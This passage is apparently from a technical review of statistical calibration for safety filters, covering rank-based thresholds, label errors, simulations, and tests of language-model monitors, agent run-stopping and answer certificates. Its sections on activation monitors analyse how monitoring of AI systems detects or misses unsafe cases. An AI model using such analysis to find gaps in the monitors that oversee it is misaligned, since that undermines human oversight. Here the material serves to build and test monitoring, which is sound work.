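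The score may come from any training procedure, including a random one, as long as the calibration samples are independent of the training data. Once training is over, the score is a fixed function, and the theorem applies to it. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore divide their labelled runs into two parts, using one to learn the score and the other to set the threshold.

Their score is the probability of the run's scores so far if the run will fail, divided by their probability if it will succeed. If this ratio were exact, no calibration would be needed. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/ε during a successful run would be at most ε, so a threshold of 20 would limit false alarms to 5%. A learned ratio is only approximate, and its errors could raise the false-alarm rate to any level. Ranking the maximum ratios from fresh runs restores the guarantee, because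 the ranking theorem doesn't require the ratio to be accurate.

Freezing the score also means that each new version of a model needs a new calibration, and Gao notes that the guarantee does not hold simultaneously over a series of redeployments. If a team recalibrates 20 times on independent data and each threshold has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low is 64%. A team that wants 95% confidence in all 20 can divide δ by 20.

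### Choosing among several classifiers

Engineers usually have several candidate scores. They may train a classifier with many settings, calibrate each version on the same data, and keep the one that accepts the most safe inputs. That choice favours versions whose thresholds came out too low by chance, because a lower threshold accepts more inputs, both safe and unsafe.

The bias affects marginal guarantees too, and the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues includes an exercise on one case. Consider two useless scores, each an independent random number between 0 and 1, and 19 unsafe calibration samples. For either score alone, setting the threshold at the largest calibration score gives an average miss rate of 1/20, or 5%. If the engineer calibrates both and keeps the one with the lower threshold, the average rises to 7.4%.

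For a fixed list of m classifiers, Carlevaro and colleagues multiply the failure probability by m. All m thresholds satisfy the bound at once with probability at least

1 − m · B(r − 1; n, ε).

The engineer may then choose among the classifiers by any criterion, including their performance on the calibration set. Each classifier must meet the binomial tail condition with δ/m in place of δ to keep the confidence at 1 − δ. This is the Bonferroni correction again, needed here because the accepted regions of separately trained classifiers are not generally nested.

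With this correction, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of m. At ε = δ = 5% and r = 1, one classifier needs 59 samples, ten need 104 and 100 need 149. With 100 samples, rank 1 has a failure probability of 0.59% per classifier, so up to eight classifiers stay within the 5% limit. Carlevaro and colleagues use simulated data to compare 27 versions of a classifier that encloses the safe samples in a sphere. Their 2,064 calibration samples are enough for a failure probability of one in a million per version, so the probability that the bound fails for any of the 27 is at most 27 in a million.

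The number m has to include every classifier the engineer could have chosen, not just those that looked promising on the calibration data. The correction is unnecessary if the engineer picks the classifier using the training data or a third set of samples, then calibrates only that one.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) also uses δ/m for m predictors, but it bounds the whole distribution of losses. Its bounds hold for all ranks at once, so an engineer can choose the risk level after seeing the scores, which the ordinary theorem does not allow. The individual limits are weaker as a result. The simplest such bound adds the same margin at every threshold, which is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 samples and 95% confidence. The limit at the largest score is therefore 3.9%, compared with 0.3% for a rank fixed in advance. Snell and colleagues use statistics more sensitive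 to the extremes of the distribution, where safety thresholds usually lie.

### When a random number of samples fixes the decision

The r largest scores determine T_r, and deleting the other samples would not change it. Many procedures have such a set of deciding samples, but its size may vary from one calibration set to another. Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, works out when it is correct to count the deciding samples afterwards and use that count as r.

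Suppose a filter has two suspicion scores, one for violence and one for fraud, and an engineer calibrates it on 20 safe samples. Each threshold is the largest calibration score of its type, and the filter flags an input if either score exceeds its threshold. If the same sample has the highest score of both types, it alone determines both thresholds, and otherwise two samples do.

If the two scores are independent for safe inputs, the average false-alarm rate is 9.3%, whether one sample or two set the thresholds. An engineer who finds that one sample set both might mistakenly apply the Beta law with r = 1, which gives 1/21, or 4.8%. But the same sample ranking highest on both scores is a coincidence, and it gives no information about how high the thresholds are.

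Calafiore's theorem covers procedures that meet two conditions. Suppose we leave some samples out and calibrate on the rest.

- The samples left out all stay within the new limits exactly when none of them was a deciding sample in the full set.
- If all the deciding samples are kept, they are also the deciding samples of the smaller set.

Both T_r and the two-score filter meet these conditions. Let V be the exceedance probability of the resulting rule, K the number of deciding samples, and p_n(k) the probability that K = k with n samples. Then for every whole number M ≥ 0,

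average of (1 − V)^M, given K = k, equals [p_(n+M)(k) / p_n(k)] · [C(n, k) / C(n + M, k)].

These averages determine the whole distribution of V. The second factor alone would give the Beta law with parameters k and n − k + 1, so this law is correct exactly when p_n(k) stays the same as samples are added. This holds for T_r, where K is always r. For the two-score filter, p_n(1) is 1/n, which falls as n grows. With n = 20, k = 1 and M = 1, both factors are 20/21. Their product is 0.907, which gives the average false-alarm rate of 9.3%.

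The engineer can often avoid the calculation, because Calafiore also proves that if K never exceeds some number s, the binomial tail condition with r = s is sufficient. The two-score filter therefore needs 93 samples for ε = δ = 5%, the same as T_2. Calibrating the two scores separately, with half of ε and half of δ for each, would require 146 samples.

Both conditions are essential. Calafiore gives the example of points drawn at random on a circle of circumference 1, with a rule that rejects new points falling in the largest gap between neighbours. With 20 points, the risk is always above 5%, since 20 unequal gaps that add up to 1 must include one longer than 1/20. The natural choice seems to be r = 2, because two points mark the ends of the gap, but the Beta law would then give only a 74% chance that the risk is above 5%. The first condition fails because leaving out a point merges the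 gaps on either side of it and can create a new largest gap around that point.

The count of deciding samples gives no useful guarantee for an arbitrary procedure. Calafiore constructs procedures that can produce a given count, but whose risk is arbitrarily close to 100% whenever they do.

### Wrong labels

People who label inputs make mistakes. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real databases are wrong. They study how such errors affect the umbrella algorithm, which limits the miss rate by setting its threshold from the ranked scores of the unsafe samples.

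If some safe inputs are mislabelled "unsafe", the calibration set contains both kinds. Safe inputs usually have higher scores, so the mislabelled ones rank near the top and raise the threshold. The filter becomes too strict, and the miss rate falls below its limit.

In an example by Yao and colleagues, unsafe scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and safe scores with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. Of the samples labelled unsafe, 15% are really safe. The threshold is 2.52, the score that 5% of the samples labelled unsafe exceed. Only 0.6% of truly unsafe inputs score above it, well within the 5% miss-rate limit, but the filter flags 70% of safe inputs. With correct labels, the threshold would be 1.645 and the filter would flag 36% of safe inputs.

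Label errors are more dangerous when a filter is calibrated on safe samples. Unsafe inputs mislabeled as "safe" have high suspicion scores, so they raise the alarm threshold. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the filter may now miss 70% of unsafe inputs instead of 36%, and the guarantee gives no indication of this.

### Correcting for label errors

Yao and colleagues modify the umbrella algorithm to recover what the wrong labels cost. Let m₀ be the proportion of truly unsafe inputs among those labelled unsafe, and m₁ the proportion of truly unsafe inputs among those labelled safe. With perfect labels, m₀ is 1 and m₁ is 0. For a threshold t, the apparent miss rate is the proportion of inputs labelled unsafe that score above t. It exceeds the true miss rate by

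D(t) = (1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁) · [A_S(t) − A_U(t)],

where A_S(t) and A_U(t) are the proportions of inputs labelled safe and unsafe that score above t. Only the first factor depends on the true labels. The engineer can estimate the second from the labels as they are.

In the example, m₀ is 85% and m₁ is 15%. At a threshold of 2.52, the filter accepts about 25.7% of the inputs labelled safe and 5% of those labelled unsafe, a difference of 20.7 percentage points. Multiplying that difference by 0.15/0.70 gives 4.4 points, which is the gap between the apparent miss rate of 5% and the true rate of 0.6%.

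The adjusted algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide the samples labelled unsafe into three parts, for training the score, choosing the threshold and estimating D. Divide those labelled safe into two parts, for training and for estimating D.
2. For each candidate threshold, calculate the upper limit on the apparent miss rate from its rank, as in the original algorithm.
3. Subtract the estimate of D, or zero if the estimate is negative.
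4. Choose the lowest threshold for which the result is at most ε.

With perfect labels, D is zero and the algorithm is the same as the original. Otherwise, its threshold is no higher than the original's, so it flags no more safe inputs than the original does. The confidence is only approximately 1 − δ, because D is an estimate and the chosen rank now depends on the data. The proof also assumes independent samples, a score that still tends to rank inputs labelled safe above those labelled unsafe, and some smoothness in the score distributions.

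The engineer rarely knows m₀ and m₁, so has to supply bounds that understate the amount of mislabelling. If the engineer believes that 20% of the samples labelled unsafe are really safe when the true figure is 15%, the subtraction is about 44% too large and the threshold may be too low. An unbiased estimate will overstate the mislabelling about half the time, so it isn't good enough. Yao and colleagues confirm in a simulation that the algorithm loses its high-confidence control with such estimates. They leave the bounds to experts in the field, so the guarantee depends on the experts' judgement.

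The most restrictive assumption, made in the model that Yao and colleagues use, is that mislabelled inputs are a random sample of their true class. Reviewers are more likely to mislabel unsafe inputs that look safe, and these may also get high scores. Suppose reviewers label as safe the 10% of unsafe inputs with the highest scores. If 5% of the remaining unsafe inputs score above the threshold, the true miss rate is 10% + 0.05 · 90%, or 14.5%. The original umbrella algorithm is conservative under random mislabelling, but here its miss rate can be almost three times the 5% limit.

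Labelling mistakes can weaken the joint guarantee even when they are random. If reviewers overlook a random 10% of unsafe inputs, the rest are still a random sample of the unsafe class, so the miss-rate guarantee still holds. In the joint guarantee, however, each overlooked input counts as a trial without an error. The limit therefore covers only the accepted inputs that reviewers would have labelled unsafe, which are 90% of the accepted unsafe inputs. A stated limit of 1% then allows a true joint probability of up to about 1.1%.

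## Simulations in which the true risk is known

A claim of 95% confidence describes how often the bound holds across many calibration sets, but an engineer usually has one. A test set does little to check that claim, because it roughly estimates the risk of a single threshold. Even an exact measurement would show only whether the bound held for that one calibration set.

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the distribution of the scores. A computer draws a calibration set, sets the threshold, and works out the threshold's true risk from the known distribution. After thousands of repetitions, the researcher can count how often the bound failed.

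For T_r with continuous scores, the Beta law gives this failure rate exactly, so a simulation mostly checks the code. Simulations are more informative for procedures that have no proof or whose proof gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. They can also show how far the risk exceeds the limit when a bound fails. In the simulations below, a high score means "looks safe" or, for a language model's reasoning, "looks correct".

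### An early test of the rank rule

In *Neyman-Pearson classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics* (2018), the published version of their 2016 preprint, Tong, Feng and Li compared the umbrella algorithm with two common ways of choosing a threshold. Scores were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for unsafe inputs and 2 for safe ones. Each of 1,000 simulated data sets contained 1,000 inputs, about half of them unsafe. They aimed for a miss rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence.

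The most obvious method takes the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of the unsafe samples exceed. The true risk at this threshold exceeded the limit in about half of the data sets, much as the theorem predicts. With 500 unsafe samples, the threshold is T_26, which has a failure probability of 55%.

Five-fold cross-validation, which splits the unsafe samples into five parts and averages the miss rates measured on each, did no better. The score needed no training here, so the average over five equal parts is the same as the miss rate on all the samples together. The umbrella algorithm kept the miss rate below 5% in at least 95% of the data sets, matching its proven guarantee.

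In another simulation, Tong and colleagues took candidate thresholds from one data set and chose among them by their miss rates on a second. Every chosen threshold had an observed miss rate of at most 5%, but about 30% of them had a true miss rate above 5%. Using fresh data did not prevent this, because the choice still depended on how the thresholds happened to perform on those data.

### Different classifiers, the same failure rate

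The theorem implies that the failure rate should not depend on the classifier. Tong and colleagues tested this with six classification methods, including logistic regression and random forests, on two kinds of simulated data. For each of the 12 combinations, they generated 1,000 data sets and applied the umbrella algorithm, which left about 250 unsafe samples per data set for calibration. They then measured each threshold's error rates on a million new inputs.

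The miss rate exceeded 5% in 2.0% to 3.6% of data sets, depending on the combination, and averaged 2.8% in every combination. These figures are close to what the theorem gives for 250 samples, where the largest valid rank is 7. At that rank, the probability of failure (a miss rate above 5%) is 3.1%, and the average miss rate is 7/251, or 2.8%. The failure rate is below the permitted 5% because ranks are whole numbers, and rank 8 would fail 6.5% of the time. The average false-alarm rate, which the theorem does not control, ranged from 19% to 45%.

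The simulation also tested a variant whose safety bound is unproven. This variant repeats the random split into training and calibration samples several times, builds a filter from each split, and accepts an input if at least half of the filters accept it. With 15 splits, the miss rate exceeded 5% in at most 0.5% of data sets. The false-alarm rate barely changed on average, but it varied less from one data set to the next.

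In their later paper on small samples, Tong and colleagues simulated harder problems, with thousands of measurements per input. They again ran 1,000 repetitions, this time with δ = 10%. The table shows the failure rates for three classifiers alongside the theorem's prediction.

| Measurements per input | Unsafe calibration samples | Limit on miss rate | Predicted failure rate | Observed failure rates |
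|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 5.8% | 5.4% to 6.8% |
| 2,000 | 150 | 10% | 6.0% | 7.3% to 8.1% |
| 3,000 | 200 | 20% | about 9% | 7.9% to 9.9% |

The failure rate in the second row is somewhat higher than predicted, but error in the measured miss rates could explain this. Tong and colleagues measured the miss rates on a test set with 10,000 unsafe inputs, which gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points at a miss rate of 10%. If the test set overstated every miss rate by that amount, the apparent failure rate would rise from 6.0% to 7.5%. They warn that their failure rates are approximate, both for this reason and because they ran a limited number of repetitions.

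An ordinary classifier, trained to make as few errors as possible overall, exceeded the limit in 76% to 100% of repetitions. The threshold that assumes normally distributed measurements almost never did, but in the second problem it flagged 82% of safe inputs, compared with 25% for the umbrella algorithm with the same score. The simulated data satisfied that threshold's assumptions exactly, so the excess flagging came from its formula, which is too strict when the score uses many measurements.

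### Certificates for the unsafe share

The failure rate of the grid certificate is harder to predict, because the procedure searches up to 20 thresholds and may abstain. Balaji turned to simulation because real test sets are too small to show whether an issued certificate is wrong. He gave incorrect solutions normally distributed scores with mean 0 and correct ones scores with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1, and chose μ to produce a given AUROC. If u is the proportion of incorrect solutions and A(t) is the probability that a standard normal value exceeds t, the true error rate among solutions that score above t is

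R(t) = u · A(t) / [u · A(t) + (1 − u) · A(t − μ)].

The simulations matched the values of u, the AUROC and the sample size from four real combinations of model and score. For each combination, they set the target ε at three quarters of u and then at half of u, and drew 20,000 calibration sets at δ = 10%.

In the table, "needed" is the certification floor, the smallest number of accepted samples that can pass if none is incorrect. "Available" is the average number of calibration samples above the loosest threshold that truly meets the target, calculated here from the formula for R(t).

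| Incorrect solutions | AUROC | Samples | Target ε | Needed | Available | Certificate issued | Wrong when issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 42 | 142 | 56% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 8% | 64 | 118 | 8.9% | 2.1% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 42 | 126 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 64 | 75 | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 16.5% | 30 | 66 | 12% | 1.7% |
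| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 46 | 47 | 0.4% | 69% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.75% | 76 | 115 | 1.9% | 15% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 4.5% | 116 | 51 | 0.01% | 100% |

If abstentions count as successes, the certificate failed in at most 0.3% of calibration sets in every setting. But the chance that an issued certificate was wrong ranged from 0.3% to 100%.

The "needed" and "available" columns explain most of this range. In the first row, many thresholds accept enough samples to pass and still meet the target comfortably. In the row with 69%, a certificate needs at least 46 accepted samples without an error, while a threshold that accepts more than about 47 usually misses the target. The procedure can therefore certify only thresholds near or beyond the acceptable limit, and only after a lucky run of correct solutions. In the last row, any threshold loose enough to pass is almost certain to miss the target.

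Even with 20,000 draws, some of these percentages are based on few certificates. The 69% comes from about 50 wrong certificates out of 72, so its standard error is about five percentage points, and the 100% comes from only two certificates.

### How wrong the wrong certificates were

For most wrong certificates, the true error rate was only slightly above the target. Excluding the last row of the table, the median overshoot ranged from 4% to 12% of the target across settings, and the 90th percentile ranged from 13% to 28%. With a target of 11%, for example, half of the wrong certificates had a true error rate of about 12.2% or less, and 90% had one of about 13.5% or less. The two certificates in the last row had true error rates of about 7% against a target of 4.5%, overshooting it by 54% and 63%.

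An operator might well accept an error rate of 12.2% instead of 11%. But the overshoots are small because R(t) changes smoothly in this model. If a group of incorrect solutions had nearly the same high score, a slightly looser threshold could let in the whole group.

### Two reasons for a low failure rate

The overall failure rate of at most 0.3% is less than a thirtieth of the permitted 10%. Much of the gap comes from the Bonferroni correction, which allows each of the 20 candidates a 0.5% chance of error. Candidates that meet the target cannot produce a wrong certificate, and those that miss it by a wide margin almost never pass, so only the few that narrowly miss it contribute much to the failure rate.

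A low overall failure rate can come from reliable certificates or from abstaining, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two. The certificate failed in 0.14% of calibration sets in the first row of the table and in 0.25% in the row with 69%. In the first row, the certificates were very reliable but stricter than necessary, accepting about 58% of solutions on average when the loosest acceptable threshold would accept 92%. In the other row, there were hardly any certificates, and most were wrong.

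FS-floor, the fixed-sequence procedure, uses more of the permitted error than the grid does. Balaji found that its failure rate was at most 5.5% in every setting he simulated. In the first setting of the table, FS-floor issued a certificate for 85% of calibration sets, compared with 56% for the grid, and raised the average proportion of solutions accepted from 32% to 64%, counting abstentions as zero. About 6% of its certificates were wrong, compared with 0.3% of the grid's. In the setting where 52% of the grid's certificates were wrong, FS-floor issued certificates for 12% of calibration sets, compared with 0.5% for the grid, and about 18% of them were wrong. With a good score, the grid's certificates are therefore more reliable but FS-floor accepts more solutions, while with a weaker score FS-floor can do better on both counts.

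### What the normal model leaves out

A simulation tests a procedure only on the distributions that the researcher chose, so an invalid procedure can appear valid. Balaji also simulated a search that tests every possible number of accepted samples at the full δ, starting from the first one that passes. This search has no proof of validity, because its starting point depends on the calibration data. With δ = 10%, its failure rate stayed below 8% in all eight settings. But in the earlier example of a score unrelated to safety, it would issue a wrong certificate for about 23% of calibration sets, so it is not valid at that δ.

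The normal model also makes the search easier than it may be in practice. When both groups of scores are normal with the same standard deviation, raising the threshold always lowers the error rate among accepted solutions. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a harder test with a target error rate of 20%. With outputs ranked from most to least trusted, the error rate is 2% in the first 20% of outputs, 60% in the next 15%, 2% in the next 25%, 60% in the next 15%, and 12% in the rest. A filter that accepts the top 20% of outputs therefore has an error rate of 2%. The rate rises to 27% when the filter accepts 35%, falls to 16.5% at 60%, and rises again to 25% at 75%. The acceptable thresholds form two separate ranges, and a search that stops at its first failure may never reach the second.

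Balaji's simulated samples are also independent and correctly labelled, and new solutions follow the same distribution as the calibration set. His results therefore cannot show how often real data violate these conditions or how much harm that does.

Simulation can still help with planning. In Balaji's model with 16% incorrect solutions and a target of 12%, FS-floor needs about 200 labelled problems to issue a certificate most of the time when the score has an AUROC of 0.76, and about 500 to accept half of the solutions on average. With an AUROC of 0.66, even 3,000 problems are not enough to accept half.

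Balaji compared such forecasts with results on real maths problems for 21 combinations of model and score. With the target at three quarters of the model's error rate, FS-floor issued certificates for 28% of calibration sets on average, and the forecasts for individual combinations were off by 10 percentage points on average. The forecasts were better at ranking the combinations, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between the forecast and actual rates.

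## Tests on held-out data

Tests on held-out data use real scores instead of simulated ones, so the test samples give only an estimate of the true risk.

When a researcher splits one dataset at random and no scores tie, on average a fraction r/(n + 1) of the test samples from the ranked class will exceed T_r. A large departure from this fraction suggests a mistake in the code or in the description of the results. The tests are most informative about the other class, which the theorem doesn't cover. They measure how many unsafe inputs a monitor catches when safe samples set the threshold, or how many safe actions a filter refuses when unsafe samples set it.

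### Alarm thresholds for language-model monitors

Gao tested monitors that use a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. A high score marks a sample as suspicious, and the threshold comes from safe samples, so the bound limits the false-alarm rate, here with 95% confidence. In each setting, Gao compared an activation monitor with one that uses only the visible text and context, and with a joint monitor that combines the two.

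Three of the settings were as follows:

- In Models Under Pressure, the monitor predicts whether an input describes a high-stakes situation. "Safe" here means low-stakes.
- In LASR, it predicts whether the model Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request. A "safe" request is one that the model answers.
- In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent operates business software through a browser, and the monitor predicts before each action whether the task will fail.

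In a fourth setting, AgentDojo, the false-alarm rate was almost twice the 10% limit, which suggests that the calibration and test data differ.

The table gives the joint monitor's results. The "average" column is r/(n + 1).

| Setting | Safe calibration units | Budget | Rank | 95% limit | Average | Observed false-alarm rate | Positive cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 5% | 1 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 64% |
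| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 10% | 3 | 8.8% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 5% | 12 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 72% |
| LASR | 372 | 10% | 28 | 9.9% | 7.5% | 9.1% | 78% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | none | none | none | none | none |

The joint monitor stayed within its budget each time. Across all three monitors, the first two settings give twelve false-alarm rates. Only one was over budget, for the text-only monitor on LASR, which flagged 11.8% of safe requests against a budget of 10%. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a rate that high has a probability of roughly 2% with about 490 safe test requests. One such result among twelve is weak evidence of a problem.

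Of the 969 LASR test requests, 207 also appear in the dataset's official training set, and 52 of those are in the calibration set. This overlap could have inflated the results. On the other 762 requests, the joint monitor detected 71% of refusals at the 5% budget and 77% at the 10% budget, so the overlap made little difference.

Before looking at the detection rates, Gao required a rate of at least 80% at both budgets. Neither joint monitor met this requirement, although their AUROCs were 0.957 and 0.935. A high AUROC can go with poor detection. Suppose 5% of safe inputs score higher than 40% of the unsafe ones, and all other safe inputs score lower than every unsafe one. The AUROC is 0.98, but any threshold with a false-alarm rate below 5% must be above some of those high-scoring safe inputs, and therefore above 40% of the unsafe ones, so it catches at most 60% of unsafe inputs.

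### Too few samples or too little separation

A monitor can miss its detection target because the calibration set is too small or because the score doesn't separate the classes well enough. More calibration data help only with the first problem.

ST-WebAgentBench is a clear case of too few samples. The activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874, but the lowest false-alarm limit that its 23 safe calibration units could support was 12.2%, so the procedure abstained at both budgets. A threshold at 5% would have required 36 more safe calibration units. Each unit is a task template, which several similar runs can share, so the sample is much smaller than the number of runs or actions. The test set's 173 completed runs produced 2,237 scored actions but contained only 28 safe templates. Gao rightly refuses to count a false-alarm rate of zero as a success when the monitor never raises an alarm.

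In Models Under Pressure, the small calibration set probably explains part of the shortfall. With 69 safe inputs, a 5% budget leads to a threshold with an average false-alarm rate of only 1.4%. The looser threshold chosen for the 10% budget had an observed false-alarm rate of 2.3% and detected 74% of high-stakes inputs, compared with 64% for the stricter one. The looser threshold therefore seems to meet the 5% budget too, but 69 samples are too few to certify that.

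LASR had 372 safe requests, so its thresholds were closer to the budget. Gao also tried the activation monitor with nominal thresholds, which leave out the margin needed for 95% confidence. At the 5% budget, this raised detection only from 72% to 75%, so the main problem was the monitor's weak separation of safe and unsafe requests. At the 10% budget, detection reached 81%, but the false-alarm rate was 11.4%. The near miss at 10% was therefore partly due to sample size.

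Better separation requires a better score, and training for a higher AUROC may not produce one. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a score to do well only at false-alarm rates of up to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This result is tentative because the test results were already known. A similar score for the 5% budget, with its design fixed beforehand, reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

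The activations added useful information. At the 5% budget, the joint monitor detected 11 percentage points more of the refusals in LASR than the text-only monitor did (95% interval 8 to 14). In Models Under Pressure the gain was 26 points (15 to 43), but this interval understates the uncertainty because it accounts only for variation in the test data, and each monitor's threshold was a single extreme calibration score. At the 10% budget, where the third-largest score sets the threshold, the gain was 8 points and the interval included zero.

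### Stopping runs that will fail

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of maths problems and three sets of questions. E-valuator ranks the highest score of each successful run. Two of the three agents tested, Aviary and OctoTools, call external tools, and the third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasons step by step. After each step, a second model called a verifier estimates the probability that the run will succeed. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70.

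In each of 50 random splits, 20% of the runs were for calibration and 80% for testing. Half of the calibration runs trained the score, and the other half set the threshold. For a target α, Sadhuka and colleagues set ε to 0.9α and δ to 0.1α, so that the average false-alarm rate would be at most α. They compared E-valuator with four other rules:

- The raw verifier stops a run when its estimated probability of success falls below α.
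- The calibrated verifier does the same after an adjustment intended to make the estimates match observed success rates.
- Randomized Ville uses E-valuator's learned ratio but takes its threshold from a version of Ville's inequality, which requires the ratio to be exact.
- The PAC verifier applies the rank rule directly to the verifier's estimates.

E-valuator and the PAC verifier kept the average false-alarm rate within the target on all six datasets. Because the splits were random, this mostly confirms that the code was correct. The failures of the other rules are more informative. Randomized Ville exceeded the target on four of the six datasets, probably because the learned ratio was inaccurate.

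The calibrated verifier also exceeded the target on some datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues use a small example to explain why accurate probabilities aren't enough. Suppose that out of 20,000 runs, 19,800 each have a 0.5% chance of success and 200 each have a 50% chance. If all of them finish, about 99 runs in the first group and 100 in the second will succeed. A rule that stops every run with less than a 1% chance of success stops the whole first group. Even though the probabilities are correct, the rule stops about half of the runs that would have succeeded, which is a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

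The results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, show the trade-off at a target of 40%.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 60% | 84% |
| Randomized Ville | 41% | 84% |
| PAC verifier | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator and the PAC verifier use the same rank rule, and for continuous scores the average false-alarm rate doesn't depend on the score, so their rates should have been similar. Ties probably explain the gap. On this dataset the verifier is a language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, which writes its estimate as text, so many runs may share the same lowest estimate. E-valuator's ratio combines the estimates from several steps and should have fewer ties. If ties are the cause, some of E-valuator's advantage comes from using more of the permitted false alarms, and the comparison doesn't measure how much better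 it ranks the runs.

A limit of 40% would be far too loose for most safety filters, but it makes more sense when the aim is to save computation. On the MATH dataset, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens (the units of text a model generates) and got 49% of answers right, compared with 57% when every run continued to the end. The raw, calibrated and PAC verifiers needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. In a separate test on MATH, 100 labelled runs were enough to keep the average false-alarm rate within the target, but both error rates varied more from split to split than with larger calibration sets.

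### How often a certificate is available

Balaji tested certificates that limit, with 90% confidence, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, with 67 to 158 calibration problems per model. A high score means that an answer looks correct. The main comparison used three scores: the model's confidence in its own text, features decoded from its internal states, and a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on those states.

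The first target was the model's own error rate. Accepting every answer already meets this target, so it tests whether the procedure can confirm something that is true by construction. The second target was three quarters of that rate. The table shows results for the grid certificate with the probe, the best of the three scores. Acceptance figures are averages over 1,000 calibration and test draws and count an abstention as zero.

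| Model | Calibration problems | Error rate | Certificate issued, first target | Answers accepted | Certificate issued, second target | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 64% | 96% | 49% | 38% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 93% | 72% | 62% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 54% | 34% | 21% | 9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 22% | 31% | 23% | 6% | 3% |
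| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 39% | 31% | 11% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 5% | 4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

At the first target, the procedure issued a certificate for between 2% and 96% of calibration sets, depending on the combination of model and score. At the second target, it issued one for at most 10% of calibration sets in 15 of the 21 combinations, and average acceptance reached 10% in only two combinations.

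These averages don't show that, at the first target, the procedure either abstained or accepted a large share of the answers. When it did accept answers, it accepted between 32% and 86% on average, depending on the combination. This happens because of the certification floor, the smallest number of accepted samples that can pass. For Qwen3-8B, the 58 highest-scoring of the 74 calibration answers would all have to be correct, although the full set contains about seven wrong ones. At a fixed target of 5%, the floor is 104 answers, and four of the seven calibration sets have fewer than that. At that target, every combination accepted at most about 0.1% of answers on average.

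Some of the targets are also very loose. For the smallest model, a target of three quarters of its error rate is 48%, so even a valid certificate would allow almost half of the accepted answers to be wrong.

FS-floor, the fixed-sequence procedure, raised average acceptance across the 21 combinations from 21% to 39% at the first target and from 5% to 16% at the second. At half the model's error rate, acceptance was still only 3%. Balaji also replaced the Clopper–Pearson limit in the grid certificate with two other valid bounds, but neither increased acceptance for any combination.

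Across the seven models, acceptance at the first target tended to rise with the AUROC of the probe (rank correlation 0.79) and fall with the model's accuracy (−0.43), though seven models are too few to establish a general rule. The probe accepted 1.8 times as many answers as the confidence score on average (geometric mean), which suggests that the models' internal states contain useful information that the confidence score misses.

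### When a small batch gets all or nothing

Balaji also tried conformal selection, which limits the expected proportion of wrong answers among those accepted from a batch. This is a marginal guarantee. The method compares each new answer with the n₀ wrong answers in the calibration set and computes

p = (1 + number of wrong calibration answers that score at least as high) / (n₀ + 1).

A small p means that few wrong answers scored as well as the answer being tested. From a batch of m answers, the method accepts the R with the smallest p, where R is the largest number for which the R-th smallest p is at most εR/m.

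No value of p can be below 1/(n₀ + 1), so if the method accepts any answers at all, then

R ≥ m / (ε(n₀ + 1)).

With 25 wrong calibration answers and ε = 10%, the method must accept either at least 38.5% of the batch or nothing. At the model's own error rate, it accepted nothing in 74% of trials on average. For Qwen3-8B, whose calibration sets contained only six or seven wrong answers, the method would have had to accept at least 79 answers from a batch of 55, so it could never accept any. The problem is worse for more accurate models because they produce fewer wrong answers for calibration and require a lower target.

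### Collision rates above the limit

The 2023 paper by Carlevaro and colleagues reports test results that appear to contradict its theorem. The data are 20,000 simulated braking manoeuvres by platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together and communicate. A high score means a manoeuvre looks safe, and a manoeuvre is unsafe if it ends in a collision. The theorem limits the joint probability that a manoeuvre lies inside the safety region and ends in a collision.

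Carlevaro and colleagues used 10,320 calibration samples for a limit of 1%, 2,064 for 5% and 1,032 for 10%. Under their explicit bound, each size gives a rank of 52 and a failure probability of at most one in a million. They tested three kinds of classifier with nine settings each. Of the 81 collision rates they report, 28 exceed the limit: 15 at 1%, seven at 5% and six at 10%. The highest is 16%, against a limit of 10%.

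If these figures are joint probabilities, chance can't explain them. With 2,064 samples and rank 52, the joint probability averages 52/2,065, or 2.5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Even the rates of exactly 5%, which are within the limit, are too far above that average to be due to chance.

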